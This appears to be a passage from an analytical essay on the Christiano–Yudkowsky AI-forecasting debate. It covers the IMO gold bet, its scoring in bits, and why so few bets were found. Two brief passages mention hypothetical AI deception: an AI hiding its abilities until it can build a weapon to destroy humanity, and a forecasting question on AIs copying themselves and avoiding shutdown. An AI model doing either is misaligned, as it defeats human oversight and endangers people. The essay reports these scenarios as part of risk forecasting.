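The winner was less accurate about the method. He expected an AI to learn mathematics much as AlphaZero had learned Go, by searching for proofs and training on its successes, with a language model suggesting next steps. AlphaProof came closer to this than the 2025 systems did, and it won silver. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI made a similar mistake shortly before the 2025 contest. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, mostly if the exam had at most one hard combinatorics problem. The exam had exactly one, but language models won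 the golds. In 2023, Samin had also bet on an AI winning gold, which he thought was more than 70% likely by 2027. He said afterwards that the markets had greatly underpriced it.

Different wording could also have reversed some of these outcomes. Commenting on the Vassar bet, one person gave a 30–35% chance of gold by 2026 for an AI that had not trained on earlier contest problems. Google's system would not have met that condition, because Google had given it a collection of past solutions. Others replied that the condition made little sense, since human contestants prepare by working through past problems.

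Matthew Barnett, who had discussed the odds with Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021, made a broader offer the following April. With the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, he offered to bet up to $1,000 against people who expected AGI soon. At even odds, the two would win if no more than one of a list of milestones occurred before 2026. The list included:

- winning gold in the IMO Grand Challenge;
- scoring above 90% on the MATH benchmark;
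- scoring above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge;
- using at least $1 billion of hardware to train a single model.

Barnett conceded in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. They did so because of how fast AI was improving, not because two milestones had already been met. OpenAI's o1 model later met one by scoring about 95% on a sample of MATH problems. The offer named the Grand Challenge, which has an open-source condition, so the Olympiad results met another only if that condition is ignored. Both had conceded well before any AI reached even a silver score.

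## What the Olympiad result was evidence for

Christiano wrote in February 2022 that if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit". He also said how much a gold medal would change his own AI forecasts. When AI systems reached gold in July 2025, people could therefore ask both how much more to trust Yudkowsky and how much to change their expectations of AI.

### The score in bits

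A score in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the Bayes factor. Yudkowsky gave gold a 16% probability and Christiano gave it 8%, so Yudkowsky scored log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. If no AI had won gold by 2025, Christiano would have scored log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits, which he rounded to an eighth. Scores from independent bets add, so two wins like Yudkowsky's would total two bits, which is a Bayes factor of four.

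Yudkowsky could win much more than he could lose, but he was likely to lose. If his 16% estimate was right, his expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. He would have needed about twenty independent bets of this kind to expect to finish one bit ahead.

Even twenty bets might have misled people. Yudkowsky would have to win at least three to come out ahead, and the chance of that would be about 64% if his 16% was right every time and about 21% if Christiano's 8% was.

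In the comments under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more credit for a success at 16% against 8% than for one at two-thirds against one-third. Either success is worth exactly one bit, but Yudkowsky risked less at 16% against 8%, since a failure at two-thirds against one-third would have lost him a full bit.

The score also compares only Christiano and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky still thought gold was unlikely, and the commenter who gave it 30% in 2022 beat him by about 0.9 bits. Christiano beat the superforecasters, who gave it 2.3%, by about 1.8 bits.

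*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the outcome not "super clear cut", because much of Christiano's doubt was about the hardest problem, which no AI solved. That describes his view fairly but barely changes the score. He had given AI a 4% chance of solving that problem. If Yudkowsky had given it 8%, Christiano would have gained only 0.06 bits from the failure. Yudkowsky would have had to give it 52% for Christiano to recover the bit he lost on gold (0.96/0.48 = 2).

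### Whether to double Yudkowsky's weight

In his post, Christiano originally explained how the bit of evidence should affect people who had given him and Yudkowsky equal weight. He said they should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano if an AI won a gold medal, and Christiano 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky if none did.

These ratios follow from treating each man as a bettor whose wealth is his influence. Suppose both start with 1,000 points and bet at 12%, the average of their probabilities. If each stakes the amount that makes his points grow fastest over many such bets, Yudkowsky risks 45 points and Christiano risks 333. If there is a gold medal, Yudkowsky ends with 1,333 points and Christiano with 667, a ratio of two to one. If there isn't, Yudkowsky has 955 and Christiano has 1,045, a ratio of about 1.1 in Christiano's favour.

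One commenter called this "far too strong", since neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. The commenter would have multiplied Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05 after a gold medal, and Christiano's by 1.005 without one. The commenter also wanted to consider more than whether there was a gold, for example by giving Yudkowsky more credit for one in 2022 than in 2025.

Christiano largely agreed. He said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people want to know whose model of AI is right. People also have other evidence about the two men, which may overlap with this result. He moved the advice to a footnote, where he still endorsed the method in general but said it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

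The right discount depends on how likely it is that the odds reflected the two men's wider views. Call that probability *h*, and suppose that otherwise both views really implied the same 12% chance of gold. A gold medal then multiplies Yudkowsky's relative weight by

(0.12 + 0.04*h*) / (0.12 − 0.04*h*).

This gives the full factor of 2 when *h* is 1, and 1.4 when *h* is one half. To get the commenter's 1.05, *h* must be about 7%. The same value gives Christiano a factor of about 1.007 if no AI wins, which is close to the commenter's other figure. The commenter was therefore claiming, in effect, that the odds almost certainly had nothing to do with either man's larger view.

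Christiano's side of the bet supports a low value of *h*. He had raised his probability of gold from under 4% to 8% after looking at exam papers and medal thresholds. He wrote on Manifold in 2025 that this revision was "not really about AI forecasting". He also thought he had kept his final figure lower to stay consistent with his early guesses. If he had said 10%, Yudkowsky would have won about 0.7 bits.

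But 7% seems too low for Yudkowsky's side. He doubled a public forecast because he thought people were too confident that AI would fail, and that suspicion is part of how he thinks about the future. A factor between 1.1 and 1.4 seems more reasonable than 1.05 or 2.

### The updates Christiano announced in advance

Christiano said a gold medal would perhaps raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He also said he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%.

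The Bayes factor behind each change is the new odds divided by the old odds. A 25% probability is odds of 1:3, and 40% is odds of 2:3, so gold doubled the odds. For hard takeoff, the odds went from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 7/3, or about 2.3.

A consistent forecaster who would raise a probability after one result must lower it after the other. The starting probability has to equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely each result is. For transformative AI, with *x* as the probability if no AI wins gold,

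0.25 = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92*x*, so *x* = 23.7%.

The table gives both updates, and the chance of gold that Christiano's numbers imply when each forecast is true or false.

| Forecast | Before | After gold | Required without gold | Chance of gold if true | Chance of gold if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 23.7% | 12.8% | 6.4% |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28.3% | 13.3% | 5.7% |

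Four years without a gold medal should therefore have lowered either forecast by less than two points, which is smaller than the rounding in his original numbers. His updates also fit with the bet, since the last two columns imply that he gave gold a 13.3% chance in a world heading for a hard takeoff, not far below Yudkowsky's 16%.

Christiano added that he would move in the same direction but somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, so he had committed to smaller updates than those to 40% and 50%, though he did not say how much smaller. If the weaker result carried half as much evidence, measured in bits, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to 32%, and his probability of hard takeoff from 30% to about 40%.

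Christiano also said he would make none of these updates for a silver medal. That makes sense if no gold follows, but after DeepMind's silver in 2024, traders put the chance of gold by the end of 2025 at about 69%. Someone who accepted that estimate and Christiano's updates should already have raised their probability of transformative AI by 2040 to about 35% (0.69 × 40% + 0.31 × 23.7%). On these numbers, about two-thirds of the update should have come a year before the gold medals.

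### What Christiano thought gold would not show

Christiano described the bet as mostly "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. He listed several larger questions on which he thought it had little bearing:

- **Deep facts about intelligence.** He thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems.
- **Extrapolating trends.** Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate.
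- **Continuous progress in crowded fields.** Few people had invested in theorem proving.
- **Heavy investment in economically important fields before takeoff.** Theorem proving had little economic effect.

This list is hard to reconcile with a 20-point rise in the probability of hard takeoff. Christiano's case for a continuous takeoff rests on crowded fields and heavy investment, and he said little could be learned about either from the Olympiad.

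Shorter timelines could explain part of the rise, but not all of it. On Christiano's view, a hard takeoff is more likely if powerful AI arrives sooner, because the AI industry has less time to grow large beforehand. Suppose he was certain that takeoff would be hard if transformative AI came by 2040. His overall figure of 30% would then imply a 6.7% chance of hard takeoff if it came later. Raising the chance of arrival by 2040 from 25% to 40% would raise the chance of hard takeoff only to 44% (0.40 + 0.60 × 6.7%). With less extreme chances of hard takeoff, 60% if transformative AI came by 2040 and 20% if it came later, the overall figure would rise only to 36%.

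The rest must come from direct evidence about takeoff. Christiano thought a gold medal would suggest that "sociological facts and engineering effort" limit takeoff, rather than "a slow march of smooth ML scaling". If a group could reach gold mainly by deciding to work hard on a neglected problem, then a similar effort might produce other AI abilities too. Progress could be abrupt if people made that effort suddenly.

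This is a sensible argument for some increase. But it doesn't settle whether people will neglect the problems that matter for takeoff, and Christiano thought they would not. His own reasons support a rise to perhaps 35–40% better than one to 50%, even before the reduction for failing to solve the hardest problem.

### What the 2025 result showed about timelines

The gold medals were weaker evidence of new mathematical ability than the headlines suggested. Epoch AI used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rates the hardest problems 50. The five problems the AI systems solved were rated 25 or less, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems that easy. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the American national contest in May 2025. Epoch AI thought the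 advance was mainly in reliability, because the systems produced five complete proofs with only one submission allowed per problem.

TheBayesian (2025), in *TheBayesian's Shortform*, thought it plausible that DeepMind's 2024 system would have won gold on the 2025 exam. If so, that system's silver medal had already provided most of the evidence about ability, and the improvement from silver to gold came from an easier exam. TheBayesian was much more surprised that ordinary reasoning models had won gold in the way OpenAI described.

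The method probably matters more for timelines than the medal. Christiano recalled in 2025 that he had mainly worried about a traditional theorem prover like gpt-f winning gold in a year when four solutions were enough for gold. Such a win could have meant little outside mathematics, as commenters under *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* argued in 2023. A computer can check formal proofs, so an AI can practise on its own, and it might become superb at proofs while remaining as useless at other work as the Go program AlphaGo Zero. This objection is weaker for language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in prose, which a computer can't check in the same way.

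Christiano argued in that discussion that Olympiad problems are easier than research but "not very far away" from it. He thought the main remaining difference was time. The hardest research problems take people 100 to 1,000 times as long as Olympiad problems, or 150 to 1,500 hours if an Olympiad problem takes 90 minutes. He guessed that transformative research falls somewhere between Olympiad problems and the hardest research problems. He would have been surprised if developers could not close the gap with 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power, or an equivalent improvement in algorithms, along with suitable training data.

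He therefore expected transformative AI "well before 2030" if an AI won gold in 2023. A reader asked how this fitted with his earlier statement that gold by 2025 would raise his probability only to 40% by 2040. The earlier date of the win explains part of the difference, as the commenter who wanted more credit for a 2022 win had recognized. GPT-4 had also come out since the earlier statement, so he may have started from a higher probability.

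Some mathematicians were more cautious about the step from contests to research. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who recalled that he arrived at university with an Olympiad gold medal but was in no position to help research mathematicians. In July 2025 he considered it an open question whether AI would make that step. The same article reports that many people had by then moved far beyond Christiano's 40% by 2040, giving the same probability to dates like 2029. The Olympiad result can't account for much of that change, because even doubling the odds would only raise a probability of 25% to 40%.

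### What it showed about takeoff

Because of how AI won gold, the result is weaker evidence for a hard takeoff than Christiano had expected a gold medal to be. He had pictured a burst of effort in a neglected field. OpenAI instead credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and longer thinking time, and Google prepared for the contest by building on a general language model that had received enormous investment. This looks more like the "slow march" of scaling than a sudden push on theorem proving.

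*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* goes further and argues that the result was on trend. OpenAI's o3 model had an 80% time horizon of 20 minutes, meaning that it completed 80% of tasks of that length. The extrapolation covers nine months, three since o3's release and six for the delay between building a model and releasing it. With a doubling every three months, the horizon grows from 20 to 160 minutes, well above the 90 minutes that contestants have for each problem.

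The calculation came after the announcement and depends on its assumptions. A doubling every four months gives about 95 minutes, which is barely enough. Without the assumed delay, even the faster rate gives only 40 minutes. The calculation is still useful evidence that gold did not require a break from the pace of 2024 and 2025. But nobody could have calculated this trend when Christiano and Yudkowsky set their odds.

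Yudkowsky could point to OpenAI's own account of its success. Noam Brown said that Alexander Wei, who led the small team, had taken "a research idea few believed in" and used it to get a result even fewer thought possible. That resembles the neglected discoveries in Yudkowsky's argument about secrets. But the idea gave OpenAI no lasting lead, since Google got the same score on the same exam with what Brown called a somewhat different approach. Christiano expected this kind of close competition in a crowded field, but Yudkowsky also expected it most of the time, so it favours Christiano only slightly.

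Christiano's last update, which he did not quantify, gives Yudkowsky more support. Christiano said a gold medal would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that "the future is hard to predict", and that his own error bars were too narrow. He later placed public progress in mathematics near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should be surprised that much about one time in ten. Others had been further off, including Wei, who forecast in 2021 that AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

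## Why so few bets were found

Christiano offered to bet on benchmark scores, programmers' wages, the size of industries, the price of computing and several other quantities, and he invited Yudkowsky to name more. Yudkowsky was willing in principle, as long as Christiano predicted something that Yudkowsky's own model implied was unlikely. After ten weeks of argument, they had produced only one clear pair of odds. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a reader's summary of the discussions, says the participants tended to speak past each other. They sometimes did, but most of the failed proposals had a more specific cause.

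| Obstacle | Clearest case |
|---|---|
| The two views agree until late in the process | Ordinary growth in world output |
| One forecast is narrow and the other is wide | Income from Codex |
| The two men have no shared measure | The speed of AI research |
| Regulation could hide the effects of better AI | Self-driving cars |
| One side cannot collect a win | 10% growth in a year "before doom" |
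| One side thinks a test is dangerous to discuss | New architectures for GPT systems |
| The two read the past differently | AlphaGo's lead over earlier Go programs |

### Agreement until late in the process

Each man thought the present world looked much as his own view would predict. Christiano planned to forecast by extending trends, and Yudkowsky replied that he could get the same forecasts by asking a superforecaster. Yudkowsky imagined trying to bet on how long AI takes to go from human level to superhuman. He would point out that this time was shrinking, Christiano would adopt the trend as his own forecast, and they would have nothing to bet on.

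*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's April 2022 assessment of the debate, gives an example of how long such agreement could last. In the example, an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper about a benchmark, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Because the growth rate stays the same, two people could agree on every measurement before the last step and still disagree about how sudden its effects would be.

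The two views also overlapped, since Christiano gave a hard takeoff a substantial chance. His Olympiad figures imply a 13.3% chance of gold with a hard takeoff and 5.7% without one. Someone who accepted those two figures but put the chance of a hard takeoff at 80% would give gold an 11.8% chance (0.8 × 13.3% + 0.2 × 5.7%). That is only about 1.5 times Christiano's 8%, even though the two disagree strongly about takeoff.

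### Narrow and wide forecasts

Suppose two people forecast how many times a product's income will double in the next five years. Both forecasts are bell curves with a median of five doublings, or 32-fold growth. The narrow forecast has a standard deviation of one doubling, and the wide one has three.

| Result | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 doublings | 50% | 50% | 1 |
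| Between 4 and 6 | 68% | 26% | 2.6 for the narrow forecast |
| Fewer than 4 or more than 6 | 32% | 74% | 2.3 for the wide forecast |
| More than 7 | 2.3% | 25% | 11 for the wide forecast |

A bet on whether income doubles more than five times cannot show which forecast is better. Even a thousandfold rise, which is almost impossible on the narrow forecast, would count only as "more than five". Either result of a bet on the middle range, from four to six doublings, favours one forecaster over the other. On average that bet yields about half a bit to whoever is right, roughly ten times what Yudkowsky could expect from the Olympiad bet. An over/under bet can also work if the line is far from the median. Christiano wanted that kind of bet for Codex, where the two men hardly differed about stagnation.

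These bets need someone to commit to the wide forecast, which Yudkowsky was reluctant to do. He thought jumps happened more often than they would in a world of ideal investors, and wanted Christiano to sell him cheap insurance against them. Christiano was probably willing to offer better than market odds against sharp rises in share prices. But Cotra pointed out that Christiano trusted markets more than Yudkowsky did, so his view gave him no reason to sell such insurance below the market price. Yudkowsky said he and Christiano would both be very reluctant to depart from a standard forecaster's price. He therefore rarely turned his general uncertainty about the world into a wide numerical forecast.

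### Measures, money and secrecy

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble agreeing on a measure even for a hypothetical result. Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine DeepMind releasing a superb translation program in 2023, with a graph showing that it matched the best earlier methods using a twelfth of the computing power. He then objected that the comparison might use a year-old system and that the new program might include a separate improvement. The cleanest test would be to train a new system to the old level with a tenth of the computing power, but he doubted that anyone would publish such data for expensive models.

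Yudkowsky expected scores on popular benchmarks to stay on trend because researchers aim at them, but he expected the benchmarks to become worse measures of the abilities people care about. He thought people's sense of how intelligent an AI is would be harder to fool, but also much harder to bet on. The two men were more likely to make the same forecast about things that were easier to measure.

Income is easy to measure, but Yudkowsky did not accept it as a measure of AI's ability, since regulators could hold back products such as self-driving cars. Alexander calls this a contingent disagreement because it depends on how governments behave rather than on how AI improves. He also lists the possibility that an AI could hide its abilities. If its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that can destroy humanity, its best plan may be to avoid attention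 for a year. In both cases AI could improve as smoothly as Christiano expects, with nothing unusual in the economic data until the end.

Neither argument rules out every economic test. Regulators have not stopped coding assistants from earning billions of dollars, and deception can't explain low income from AI in the years before it can deceive anyone.

Yudkowsky named some economic signs that would count against him. He said that investment of more than $50 billion in one model would slightly favor Christiano's view over his own, and that $10 trillion might be 20 times as likely if Christiano was right. But he noted that only Christiano could win this way, because Christiano had not said either would happen soon.

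A deadline would partly fix this. If Christiano gave the $10 trillion model a 20% chance by some date and Yudkowsky gave it 1%, the absence of such a model by then would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of 1.24 (0.99/0.80). Yudkowsky also asked for signs that would worry Christiano. Christiano's examples included a DeepMind demonstration that created perhaps ten times as much value as the company's R&D had cost, but he gave no date or probability for it.

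Secrecy blocked fewer bets, but they were among the most relevant. Yudkowsky withheld one test, which concerned new architectures. The better such a test is at identifying a missing ingredient of AGI, the more reason he has to keep it private.

### Arguments about the past

On 21 September Christiano suggested that he and Yudkowsky should probably reconcile their views of historical technologies before making bets, but they had at least as much trouble agreeing about history as about the future.

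They could not even agree on whether a well-known forecast had failed. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10 trillion operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky remembered him as right about chips but wrong about AI, since humanlike AI had not arrived when supercomputers became fast enough. Christiano and Cotra thought Moravec had expected it when personal computers reached that speed, around 2030. Christiano thought this might make Moravec one of the most accurate people of his time, even by Yudkowsky's standards. Yudkowsky suspected that people were choosing the later date in hindsight.

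Markets were falling that week over Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property company that Yudkowsky had been reading about for several weeks. He asked why anyone should expect investors to anticipate AI early and smoothly if they could not do so with a troubled company. Christiano replied that the market had drifted down 2.5% over two weeks and then fallen 1.5% from Friday to Tuesday, and invited readers to draw whatever lesson they wanted. Yudkowsky said that 2% was close to noise and that he had meant the larger swings in assets more closely tied to Evergrande.

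Alexander calls answering one analogy with another "reference class tennis", and thinks neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky entirely avoided it. He tried one comparison that matched the 500 million years since the Cambrian period to the history of AI since 1955. On that scale, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year, which would be a fast takeoff. But he calls the comparison very forced, and Christiano's argument persuaded him not to put much weight on human evolution.

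Alexander's criticism explains why history did not settle the debate, but it explains the shortage of bets less well. Two people who disagree about AlphaGo can still give different probabilities for the next result like it and bet on that. The arguments about the past hindered the search for bets mainly by taking up time that the two men could have spent writing those probabilities down.

### Why the Olympiad question worked

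The Olympiad question avoided nearly all of these obstacles. It had a clear measure and a deadline, and an AI needs neither customers nor a regulator's permission to solve the problems. Either man could win the bet before any AI catastrophe. The question was safe to discuss, and theorem proving had almost no past trend that both men could extend to the same forecast. Yudkowsky also, for once, gave a number that differed from a public forecast instead of deferring to it.

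The same features made the result weak evidence about takeoff, because Christiano's argument relies on money, competition and established trends, and theorem proving had little of these. The two men found the question easy to bet on largely because it was so far from their disagreement.

### Two readings of the failure

Christiano concluded that if his and Yudkowsky's methods give the same forecasts until the end, nothing that happens before then can show that Yudkowsky's method is better. He accepted that the same is true of his own method.

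He was right about this, but it means only that Yudkowsky can't take credit for past events. It doesn't change the probability of his forecast of the end. It also means that Christiano can't count each year of ordinary growth as a success.

Christiano's conclusion also depends on the two men agreeing beforehand, which is doubtful. Yudkowsky said he expected more upward breaks in trends and more ideas as important as the transformer. If they did disagree, the years since 2021 contain evidence about their dispute, but nobody can score it properly because neither man wrote down how many such breaks or ideas he expected.

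Yudkowsky answered that he could know how AI development ends without knowing much about what happens on the way. Someone who leaves an ice cube in a warm room, for example, can be sure it will melt without being able to predict its shape after ten minutes. But that confidence comes from having seen ice melt before and from physics tested in many other ways. Nobody has seen an AI takeoff, so Yudkowsky's confidence has to rest on his arguments about intelligence, which may be convincing but lack a record of successful predictions.

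Cotra doubted that Yudkowsky's view yielded as few predictions as he suggested. He presented himself as more uncertain than Christiano, but she pointed out that he was more confident that powerful AI would come soon, which should lead to some unusual forecasts for the years before it did. Yudkowsky answered that in 2015 he could not have said that Go in particular would break its trend. That is reasonable, but it supports betting on many trends at once rather than making no bet.

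### Organized searches for better questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has since looked for such questions more systematically. After its 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the danger from AI. In April and May 2023 it ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes 22 participants, eleven on each side. The concerned group, all AI experts, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

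The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and estimated how much each answer would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They estimated that one of the top questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, roughly one percentage point out of twenty. Neither group moved far towards the other during the study. Rosenberg (2025) presents the work in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

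One reason such questions are hard to find is mathematical. Consistent forecasters cannot expect an answer to move their own forecast on average, so either side can expect the gap to shrink only if the two sides give the question different probabilities. Suppose the concerned group thinks a question has a 40% chance of resolving yes, and the sceptics think it has a 25% chance. A yes would move the concerned group's forecast from 20% to 26%, and a no would move it to 16%. The concerned group expects its forecast to stay at 20% on average (0.4 × 26% + 0.6 × 16%), but the sceptics expect it to fall to 18.5% (0.25 × 26% + 0.75 × 16%), which is 1.5 points closer to their own.

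The groups also cared about different questions. The concerned group would learn most from results in alignment research, and the sceptics from lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. They agreed much more about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance of severe harm from AI, such as large falls in population or well-being, over that period, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. Similarly, Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected AI to be able to foom eventually, but disagreed about what would come first.

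The institute also compared each question with an oracle that simply reveals the final outcome. At least half the participants in each group had some question that was 5–10% as informative as the oracle, or better. A similar calculation for the Olympiad bet uses the changes Christiano planned to make to his probability of hard takeoff. The uncertainty in a probability *p*, measured in bits, is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

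Christiano's uncertainty about takeoff, measured as entropy, was 0.881 bits at his starting figure of 30%. He gave an 8% chance that the contest would move him to 50% (1 bit) and a 92% chance that it would move him to 28.3% (0.859 bits), so his uncertainty afterward would average 0.870 bits. He could therefore expect to gain 0.011 bits of information from the result, or about 1.3% of what he would gain by learning the answer about takeoff with certainty.

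In another study, published in 2024, the institute asked experts to build *conditional trees*. An expert starts with a distant outcome, such as human extinction by 2100, and names an earlier event that would greatly change its probability. The expert then considers which later events would matter most if that event happens, and which would matter most if it doesn't. Interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how much they would learn from the answers. By their estimates, the average question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

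That is encouraging, but the study had only eight judges, and popular questions may be a low standard. And the study measured how much a forecaster would learn from an answer, not how much the answer would narrow the disagreement between opponents.

These studies suggest that the shortage of bets in 2021 was not just due to the two debaters or their use of a chat channel. The evidence is only indirect, because the studies concerned existential risk rather than takeoff speed, and because the institute's sceptics thought AI was far less dangerous than Christiano did.

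### Which remedies meet which obstacles

Many small bets would help most when one forecast is narrow and the other is wide. Cotra proposed a bet on a group of performance measures, in which Yudkowsky would bet that more than a certain number of them would break upwards. Yudkowsky worried about how Christiano would define a break, and that both of them would set their probabilities from the same data.

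One rule would deal with the definition. Christiano writes down a forecast for each of 20 trends, including a figure that he gives a 10% chance of being too low. A trend breaks upwards if the result exceeds that figure. He can extend any trend he likes, but he must expect about two breaks. Suppose Yudkowsky expects five, or a 25% chance for each trend. If *k* trends break, the Bayes factor in his favour is

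(0.25/0.10)^*k* × (0.75/0.90)^(20 − *k*).

Five breaks would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of about 6, while two would favour Christiano by a factor of about 4. The calculation treats the trends as independent, but AI benchmarks tend to rise together, so the real evidence would be weaker.

A single list of both men's probabilities would have prevented much of the later argument about who had expected what. Yudkowsky suggested something similar. They would discuss the next three years, someone would later review their predictions, and neither would get credit for a prediction the other had endorsed. Cotra wanted a spreadsheet, but Yudkowsky thought it would take so much effort that it would probably never happen. They talked instead, and usually only one of the two men gave a number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data files are closer to the spreadsheet Cotra wanted.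 They list participants' conditional forecasts on each question, identifying each person by alias and camp.

Each side should write down its estimates before seeing the other's. Yudkowsky complained that he could not put Christiano's estimate out of his mind, and the two then began hiding their estimates behind spoiler tags.

Conditional questions can help when the two views make the same predictions until late, or when one side couldn't collect its winnings. Each man could say in advance how an event would change his forecast of takeoff, as Christiano did for the Olympiad. Yudkowsky could then gain some credit years before the end, though people may not change their minds as they said they would. Conditions can also help separate the technology's ability from the effects of regulation. For example, the two could forecast how much self-driving cars will earn in the three years after a country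 fully approves them, but the question lapses if no country does.

If a test is dangerous to discuss, Yudkowsky could instead write down which architectures he considers important and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text that does not reveal its contents. If someone later built one of those architectures, Yudkowsky could show the text to a judge, who could use the hash to check that he had not changed it.

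If two people really give the same probabilities until the end, they cannot make a near-term bet. They can only argue about the reasons for their forecasts or keep looking for a question on which they differ.
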